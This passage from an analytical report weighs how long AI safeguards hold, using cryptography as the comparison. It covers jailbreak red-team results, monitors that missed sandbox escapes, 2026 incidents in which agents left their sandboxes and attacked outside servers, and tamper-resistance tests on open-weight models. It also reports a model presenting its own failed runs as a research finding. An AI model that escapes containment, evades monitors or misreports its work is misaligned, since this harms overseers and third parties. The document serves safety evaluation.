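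The disagreement thus depends largely on whether anyone can monitor the traffic well enough. Agents produce far more text than people can read, so other models have to do most of the monitoring. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the 2026 incidents. Those that can block an action as it happens caught the behavior reliably, but one that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A sandbox that relies on such a monitor is only as trustworthy as the monitor, so developers still have to build a trustworthy model.

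Better-behaved agents would make a breach less dangerous, but they can't yet replace secure barriers. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. OpenAI found in early experiments that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when given the instructions and software from its public products. Both companies designed these tests after the incidents, and Anthropic warns that behavior in a simulation may not carry over to the real world.

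The engineers have the better case on the 2026 incidents, since competent isolation would have prevented most of them and prompt action on the early warnings would probably have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. That doesn't show that good isolation will hold against stronger models, because hardly anyone seems to have tried it on them. Irregular likewise thinks existing safeguards, properly implemented, could prevent most incidents of this kind but may not be enough as models improve. OpenAI is now trying something like this by starting to bar its riskiest tests from any direct or indirect route to the internet, with two independent layers of network controls, though some of these tests may still use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages.

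### What incident records leave out

An incident record lists the times a barrier failed but not the times it held, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Nobody has published how many sandboxes AI companies ran in 2026, how many of them a capable agent tried to leave, or how many of those attempts the barrier stopped. OpenAI says its agents made various unsuccessful attempts but gives no count. A company that runs more tests, or examines them more carefully, will also report more incidents.

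The number of unseen failures is even harder to estimate. Most of the known cases came to light as a result of OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted Anthropic to start its search. Irregular then notified the other developers within days of hearing from Anthropic. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the cases from January, April and May might still be unknown.

Anthropic's first search found three incidents but missed a fourth, because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is fairly reassuring about Anthropic, although by then the searchers knew what the four cases looked like. No other developer has described a search on that scale.

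The 2012 survey of RSA keys avoided these problems because public keys are open to anyone. Heninger's team could count the sound keys as well as the weak ones, without waiting for a victim to complain. Outsiders can't scan an AI company's sandboxes this way. METR and Redwood worked from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them, nearly all from a single week in July, although agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Their investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate.

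## Tests of AI safeguards by determined attackers

Controlled tests fill some of the gaps in incident records because the organizers know how many people attacked a safeguard, for how long, and how often they failed. Experts have defeated nearly every AI safeguard they have tested this way, though the strongest now take hours to defeat instead of minutes.

The same thing happened earlier with image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Tiny changes to a picture can fool them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018) designed an attack for each of nine published defenses from one conference, and defeated six completely and one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020) defeated all 13 defenses they examined, although the designers had tried to test them against attackers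 who adapt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) then defeated 12 defenses for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, though most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Across the three papers, 32 of 34 defenses failed at least partly, about twice the failure rate of the 2017 post-quantum entries. However, the researchers chose many of their own targets, so the true rate for all published defenses may be lower.

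### Constitutional Classifiers

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer has tried to block. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop them. The method starts from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to generate many sample requests and answers, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on these samples, one to check what the user writes and the other to check what the model writes.

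Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the prompts' success rate against Claude from 86% to 4.4%. An attacker would need about 20 times as many tries, so by this measure the classifiers added just over four bits of security. But Anthropic generated the prompts in advance, so the test didn't include attackers who adapt after failed attempts.

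Anthropic ran a private test of its safeguards in which 183 participants tried for two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Nobody succeeded. From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public try, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but then four participants did. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline case, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

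| | Private test | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Total effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline |

The two results could easily come from equally strong safeguards, even though they look contradictory. Suppose every hour of effort has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, and the true rate is one per 3,700 hours, as in the demonstration. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is then e^(−3000/3700), or 44%. The private test was too short to rule out a weakness that the public found with slightly more effort.

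The safeguard may also have been weaker in the demonstration. The prototype in the private test refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use, and by February Anthropic had a version that raised such refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Participants in the demonstration had two advantages over a real attacker. They could learn from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week.

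A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* described a replacement. A probe that needs little computing monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which evaluates the request and the answer together. Evaluating them together cut successful jailbreak attempts by more than half. The extra computing fell from 23.7% to about 1%, and the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

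### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested safeguards from several developers. Its testers pose as attackers and record how much expert time they need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says they found one for every system they tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. By contrast, some jailbreaks in Anthropic's tests damaged the model's abilities, cutting its score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to as low as 32%.

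AISI compared two leading models that came out six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, a tester jailbroke the earlier model in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later model took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The figures for 2026 concern cyberattacks instead:

| Model | Type of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model, 2024 or 2025 | Biological | 10 minutes |
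| Unnamed model, six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder, and the GPT-5.6 result from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

The time needed for a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between the two unnamed models, or just over five bits, equivalent to doubling every five weeks. At that rate, a universal jailbreak would have taken at least 280 hours by spring 2026. It took six hours, although for a different type of misuse.

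The evidence fits a one-time jump in jailbreak time in each area better than a steady trend. AISI found that other types of request were often much easier to unlock than biological ones. Its researcher Xander Davies gives typical times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). OpenAI then strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch from February 2026, and by spring a cyber jailbreak took about as long as a biological one had in 2025. Times have been published for too few models to be sure of this pattern, and there is no comparable 2026 figure for biological misuse.

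Safeguards can also improve while the time needed to break them stays flat, because attackers improve too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If its testers still need six hours with better tools, the safeguards may be considerably stronger than they were a year earlier.

Smarter models don't seem to be safer by default. AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, meaning that capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). It attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort a company puts into them, which varies widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably.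 Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, which AISI's testers jailbroke in every round. The disagreement probably stems from differences between the attackers. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of the AI model that monitors conversations and the exact wording of its policies, and immediately told the testers how its classifiers had labeled each attempt. Before launching the model on July 9, nearly three weeks before FAR.AI published its results, OpenAI had also worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported.

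OpenAI's next flagship model resisted jailbreaks better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, though OpenAI's own searches found new ones, which it then worked to block. On a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, the model by itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of successful attacks fell from 41% to 8.5%, a gain of about two bits. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI had its attacking models write the prompts to defeat earlier models, though half of the prompts came from an attacker that played no part in generating Astra's training data. OpenAI's account of these tests includes no figure for the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak, so Astra can't be added to the table.

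### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can then run the model on their own computer without any separate monitor, and the developer can't patch the copies. AISI found that basic techniques cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, a difference of about four bits.

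Researchers have tried to build protection into a model's weights. They usually state its strength as the number of fine-tuning steps it withstands, because an attacker can use fine-tuning, which is further training, to undo the protection. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) tested its method against attacks of up to 5,000 steps. A few months later, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that small changes to the fine-tuning setup could defeat this method and another. The number of steps was a poor measure of how hard the protection was to remove, because the result depended so much on how the attacker set up the fine-tuning.

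O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, took a different approach and removed text about biological threats from the training data, so that the model never learned it. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and the models had 6.9 billion parameters, so the largest attack used about

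6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2×10^19 ≈ 2^63 operations

One AI chip that does 400 trillion operations a second would finish this in less than nine hours, at a rental cost of a few tens of dollars. Collecting the text would probably be harder. The experiment is good evidence that the safeguard would hold against a casual attacker, but weak evidence that it would hold against one with a budget of even $10,000. The models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

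In October 2026 AISI reported that the same kind of filtering in open-weight protein models was effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Nobody can strengthen a model after people have downloaded it, so its protection has to last as long as the model remains useful, and in this respect it resembles a cipher.

### Scoring safeguards like ciphers

These tests rarely give an error in bits, because developers rarely state how much work a jailbreak should take. OpenAI says only that it wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort". The security margin is easier to estimate. An attacker who can pay one expert for a year has about 2,000 working hours. That is nearly 300 times the seven hours AISI needed for the better-defended of the two models it tested, so the margin is about minus eight bits. Even at $500 an hour, the six hours spent on GPT-5.5 would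 have cost $3,000. A SHA-1 collision cost more than three times as much in 2020, when SHA-1 had long been considered broken.

Attackers broke about a third of new designs in cryptographic contests within roughly a year, whereas AISI broke the safeguards of every AI system it tested up to late 2025, some in minutes.

AISI tests safeguards with access that real attackers lack. For its tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes and versions of its models without some guardrails, and turned off certain protections so that testers could attack the others separately. But cryptographers always assume that the attacker knows the whole design and lacks only the key. By that standard, AISI's tests are fair, and a safeguard that holds only while its workings stay secret is weaker than it looks, though the secrecy may still delay attackers somewhat in practice.

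An hour spent attacking an AI safeguard can achieve much more for one attacker than for another, whereas in cryptography, work measured on one computer converts fairly well to another. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours, or 80 years on a single chip, on automated searches for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. On a test of hacking tasks, the best jailbreak it found had a 10% success rate against the early safeguards, and OpenAI's fixes reduced this to zero. People at AISI nevertheless kept finding other jailbreaks within hours. Anthropic's 339 volunteers needed 3,700 hours between them to find one clearly universal jailbreak. Most of them were probably much less skilled than the people at AISI, so the difference in hours doesn't show that Anthropic's safeguard was 500 times stronger than the ones that took AISI about seven hours.

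### The case for patching

Developers reply that a safeguard doesn't have to last as long as a cipher. An attacker can work on a recorded message in private, but jailbreaking a hosted model requires sending requests to the developer, who can look for repeated attempts, close the account and fix the weakness. Anthropic says it would do this in real use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a round-the-clock response team and tests that rerun the jailbreaks found in earlier testing.

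How much patching helps depends on how quickly attackers find jailbreaks and how quickly the developer fixes them. Suppose an attacker starts looking for a new jailbreak as soon as the old one stops working, needs F hours to find it, and can use it for P hours before the developer notices and fixes it. The attacker then has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

P / (F + P)

If F is seven hours and P is three days, the share is 91%. If F rises to 300 hours and P falls to one day, the share is 7%. Patching is therefore a much stronger defense when jailbreaks are already hard to find than when an expert can find another the same day.

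The GPT-5.6 tests are closer to the bad case. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that AISI reported, but AISI found more in every round and expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after GPT-5.5's six-hour jailbreak, but according to The Decoder, AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Patches also can't take back answers that someone already has, and developers can patch only the jailbreaks they learn about, which excludes those that criminals find and don't report.

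OpenAI also argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so a jailbreak that works only once is of little use, and finding a new one for every exchange would be impractical. This is a good reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks, but it doesn't make them harder to find. Some of the universal jailbreaks AISI found for GPT-5.6 kept working through long tasks such as developing an exploit.

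AISI's own case for safeguards is more modest. Models of a given ability get cheaper to build every year, so some developer will eventually release one without good protection. Until then, safeguards on today's best models can give defenders time to prepare, a period some call an adaptation buffer. In 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, a safeguard on a leading closed model has to last for months, which is less than the decades a cipher may have to last but much longer than the six hours that GPT-5.5's safeguard lasted.

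### What time-limited tests can't show

A test that ends without a break produces a censored observation, as an unsolved prize challenge does. Anthropic's newer classifiers went 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak. If hours of effort are interchangeable, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is one universal jailbreak every 570 hours. A system no better than the one in the public demonstration would have had a 63% chance of passing the same test. The test therefore can't establish that Anthropic improved on the demonstration's result, although the other measurements suggest it did.

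Whether a safeguard passed can also depend on who defines failure. Anyone can check the factors of RSA-129 by multiplying them, but Anthropic decided which of the four winners in its demonstration had a universal jailbreak. In June 2026, within days of Claude Fable 5's launch, a researcher claimed to have broken its safeguards. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic denied that the researcher's demonstration had bypassed its classifiers. Anthropic later published a list of the harms those classifiers are and aren't meant to prevent, and a draft scale for rating jailbreak severity. If a developer published definitions like these before a test, outsiders could score the result without relying on the developer's judgment.

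The times AISI reports are for specialists, and it expects a novice would need far longer. It also warns that a model's willingness to answer doesn't show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it. The tests therefore measure the strength of one barrier, but not how much harm would follow if it failed.

Finally, a test covers only the attackers available at the time, as HAWK's failure after two years of expert review showed. In AISI's early tests, people attacked the safeguards mostly by hand, but an automated attack can now produce universal jailbreaks. The expert hours recorded in those tests may therefore overstate how long the same safeguards would last today.

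## Forecasts that AI would not reach a capability by a given date

Some arguments that an AI model is safe rest on what it can't do. For instance, if no model can guide a beginner through making a virus, developers don't yet need a safeguard against that use. The argument fails once a model gains the ability, so the date matters just as the lifetime of an encryption key does. Here a positive error in years means that the ability arrived earlier than forecast. Some of the best-known forecasts gave dates that were three to five years too late. Others overestimated AI, and the forecasts in a large survey about 2025 were nearly right on several questions.

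### Competition mathematics

MATH is a set of mathematics contest problems, and a model has to work out each answer instead of choosing from a list. In August 2021 the best score was 6.9%. Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, whose group released the problems, commissioned forecasts of the best score at the end of June in each of the next four years. The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was startled by how much progress they expected.

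The record reached 50.3% by early July 2022. Linear interpolation between the last two forecasts puts that score around the end of May 2025, so the error is +2.9 years. The forecasters had expected this progress to take almost four years, but it took 11 months. In a December 2022 talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt discussed what people should and shouldn't conclude from the miss.

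Forecasters can recover quickly from such a mistake. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023, and the result, 69.6%, was slightly below his median (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. But the forecasters he had originally hired, on a site called Hypermind, badly underestimated the next result on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published models would already give 74.2%.

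### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were specialists in these fields, and others were superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests.

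One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares this and three benchmark results with the probabilities that each group had given them:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
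|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries, so the Olympiad result alone doesn't prove the superforecasters wrong. If the four outcomes were independent, their combined probability would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the specialists'. They probably weren't independent, since a general improvement in language models would help with all four, so the tournament is evidence of one large surprise more than of four separate ones.

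The superforecasters' first answers on MATH were worse than their final ones. They initially gave a 5% chance that the record would exceed 55% in 2024, although a model reached 50% in July 2022, at about the time they answered. Steinhardt suggests some of them may have run out of time.

Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple prediction of no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Expecting little change works well on most subjects, but it may have made the superforecasters less accurate on AI.

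### Matching the best virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well someone can troubleshoot complicated laboratory procedures. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test.

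Most of those surveyed expected AI to outperform the best team on the test only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model matched that team in April 2025. The forecasts were therefore off by at least five years, or slightly less if matching the team shouldn't count as outperforming it. Because o3 passed the test within months of the survey, much of the error was about what existing models could do, and testing a model first would have helped more than better forecasting.

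The participants also estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. An expert who gave those two figures and accepts the test result should now put the risk at 1.5%. The participants estimated that the risk would rise to 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza virus, and that protection against jailbreaks, combined with compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would bring it back down to 0.4%. That lower estimate depends partly on safeguards of the kind that AISI's testers have repeatedly defeated within hours.

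### A survey about 2025

A survey that fixed all its questions in advance is better evidence than a few famous misses. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress during 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI. The last column below divides the actual gain by the gain that the median forecaster expected, so figures above 1 mean that progress was faster than forecast:

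| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Actual ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

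(The ratios are approximate, because some people answered before the organizers updated the starting scores.)

Two of the five forecasts were almost exact, and one was too high. The worst miss was on Cybench, where the score passed 62% after about seven months if it rose steadily, an error of less than half a year. These forecasts covered one year, so errors had less time to grow than in the four-year forecasts for MATH, and the forecasters had recent trends to extend.

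The forecasters were also unusual in that half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Yet even this group underestimated two dangerous abilities. One was hacking, as measured by Cybench, where some forecasters expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores. The other was helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The group gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of this risk from "medium" to "high", which OpenAI did. Many forecasters doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. The rating is weaker evidence than a test score because it reflects the company's caution as well as the model's ability.

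### Simulated company networks

AISI tests hacking with "ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over from start to finish. The first range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warned that the network was weakly defended and that ranges without defenses would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models from one another.

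That forecast was right within weeks. A newer version of the same model finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in May, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. AISI also spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with many of the defenses that security experts recommend and no deliberate way in:

| Results reported | Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
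|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. Those conditions favored the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the models' safeguards were off. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models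 more initial access than AISI intended.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The two Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them. De Zoete hadn't published a date beforehand, so nobody can calculate the error in years.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and by November the success rate on this network had risen from zero to 100%. A forecaster who looked only at that model's failures would have had little warning of the change. A good trend line might not have helped either. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the models AISI tested in the spring had already departed so sharply from earlier trends that reliable forecasting was in doubt.

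Failure on a range also depends on how much computation AISI allows. In April it stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A failure therefore meant only that the model did not succeed within that limit, much as a work factor describes only the best attack known so far.

### Forecasts that expected too much

Driverless cars and radiology are the standard examples of excessive optimism about AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later, hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla did not begin even a small service until 2025.

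Musk's forecast is easy to score because he gave a number and a year. Hinton's is harder to score because a program can read scans better than radiologists without replacing any of them. Radiologists also talk to other doctors and decide what to do about odd results.

| Forecast | Expected | Happened | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind (2021): 50.3% on MATH | May 2025 | July 2022 | +2.9 |
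| Tournament (2022): Olympiad gold | Probably after 2025 | July 2025 | Positive, size unknown |
| Virology study: AI matches the best team | After 2030 | April 2025 | About +5 or more |
| Musk (2019): a million robotaxis | 2020 | Not by the end of 2025 | −5 or lower |

Participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in other technologies. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually did. Their slow forecasts for AI therefore didn't come from a general belief that technology moves slowly.

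### Are the errors one-sided?

The direction of the errors seems to depend on the kind of task. Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics, virology questions and hacking contests, where a model answers a defined problem and someone can grade the answer. They overestimated how fast it would progress in cars and hospitals, where a new technology also has to satisfy regulators, handle rare situations and fit into existing work. Replacing a fleet of cars also takes longer than releasing a better model, which can raise benchmark scores immediately.

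This explanation has exceptions. The 421 forecasters overestimated AI's progress on software repairs, even though that is a defined task. They also greatly underestimated revenue, which depends on real-world adoption. They predicted $16 billion a year for three leading AI companies, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI thinks an outdated starting figure explains part of that gap but not most of it.

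Some recent forecasts have still underestimated the pace of AI progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores predictions that the blog's author made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time already looked too low. By summer, the author also thought it had been wrong to predict that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though a closer look made this less certain.

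The virology study, Cybench and OpenAI's biological risk rating all turned out worse than the typical forecaster expected, which is worrying for claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Three related cases are too few to calculate a reliable error rate. But the people who made these forecasts were specialists, experienced forecasters or AI enthusiasts, so ignorance of the subject is a poor explanation for their errors.

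### From a test score to real harm

A model can pass a test without gaining the ability that people fear. The virology test covers only advice, and a person still has to carry out the procedure. A randomized trial by the research group Active Site measured how much AI helped people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. This suggests that AI helped less than they had feared. They still estimated that the risk would be twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold benefit.

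Tests of hacking are closer to real attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that require a model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 39% of the "Hard" ones and none of the hardest, called "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 17% and none. Astra's results are well below a perfect score on Zero Energy, but the systems were real. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face's servers in July, before either Astra model came out, and other models have found new attacks on cryptographic schemes.

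The best evidence that high test scores can mislead comes from ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would an employee's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November 2026 none of the models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch's benchmark index, but on real work Claude scored 82% and GPT scored 65%.

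A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had also met about 65% of the grading criteria, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a manager would have rejected or revised every one of their submissions. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

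These results may understate how much of the work models can do. Epoch removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, models will always look some way short of automating the work on this test. The best score also rose by 17 points in less than a month, assuming Epoch graded both rounds the same way.

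An attacker may not need work that an employer would accept, because a single success can be enough after many failures. GPT-6.2 Astra could repeat its median attack on Zero Energy almost 60 times for $10,000. Unreliable work is a greater obstacle when each attempt is slow and expensive, or when a hidden mistake ruins everything that follows, as in a long laboratory procedure. Epoch's findings are therefore better evidence against an imminent biological threat than against an imminent hacking threat.

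### Questions that are still open

The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The question will resolve on Bostrom's judgment, though others who have seen the same models could disagree with him.

Some of the optimists' forecasts are also unresolved. Half of the respondents to the AI Digest survey, for example, expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Like the experts who forecast a code-breaking quantum computer, the optimists may turn out to have been years too early. Past accuracy doesn't yet help much to choose between the two camps. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the tournament participants' accuracy on short-term questions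 and their beliefs about long-term risks.

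## How much to discount a claim that a safeguard will hold

Suppose an AI developer claims that no funded team will find a general way around its safeguard for 12 months. Based on failure rates from cryptography, the chance that this claim holds is anywhere from 2% to 94%, depending on which cryptographic schemes you compare the safeguard with and how hard people attack it. That range is too wide to act on, but the calculation shows what a developer would have to disclose to narrow it. The calculation also assumes that cryptography is a fair comparison, which is debatable.

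### Does the record of cryptography apply to AI?

Cipher designers and AI developers both have to commit to a defense first, and motivated attackers can then study it and choose where to attack. Both also estimate its strength only from the attacks they know.

Nicholas Carlini, who has defeated many published AI defenses, points out in *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, that nobody has a general proof that AES is secure. Cryptographers spent decades proposing ciphers, attacking them and changing whatever failed. They can prove only that particular known attacks won't work on AES. AI safeguards come from the same kind of trial and error, but there has been much less of it so far.

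Carlini also warns that analogies between fields are risky because the differences probably outnumber the similarities. One difference is that a cipher only has to resist attack, whereas a model also has to be useful. Lengthening a cipher's key from 128 to 256 bits takes little extra computation, and if an attack then cut the strength to 100 bits, the cipher would still be safe. An AI developer who tightens a safeguard usually blocks more harmless requests too. A large margin therefore sacrifices more usefulness in AI than in cryptography, which is a reason to discount claims about AI safeguards more heavily.

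The range of possible attacks is another such reason. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that research on image classifiers has usually let attackers change each pixel only slightly. People attacking a language model can type anything, and if they have its weights, they can also retrain it or remove parts of it.

Rando and colleagues add that "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often use another model to judge the answers. The judge may count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even a useless one, or the attack may also fool the judge. These errors can push the estimate in either direction, so they make it less certain but not clearly too high or too low.

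A cipher's design is public and fixed, so every failed attack adds to the evidence that the version in use is secure. Companies often update their AI models without announcing it, so outsiders may learn little from a March test about the model they use in June. An AI safeguard therefore deserves less credit than a cipher for the time it has survived.

Hosted AI models have one advantage over cryptography, which is that their developers can watch for attacks and patch or withdraw the model. These measures limit how long a bypass is useful, though they don't prevent the first one. A claim about total harm therefore needs a smaller discount than a claim that nobody will bypass the safeguard. The smaller discount doesn't apply to models that anyone can download.

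### Different standards for a break

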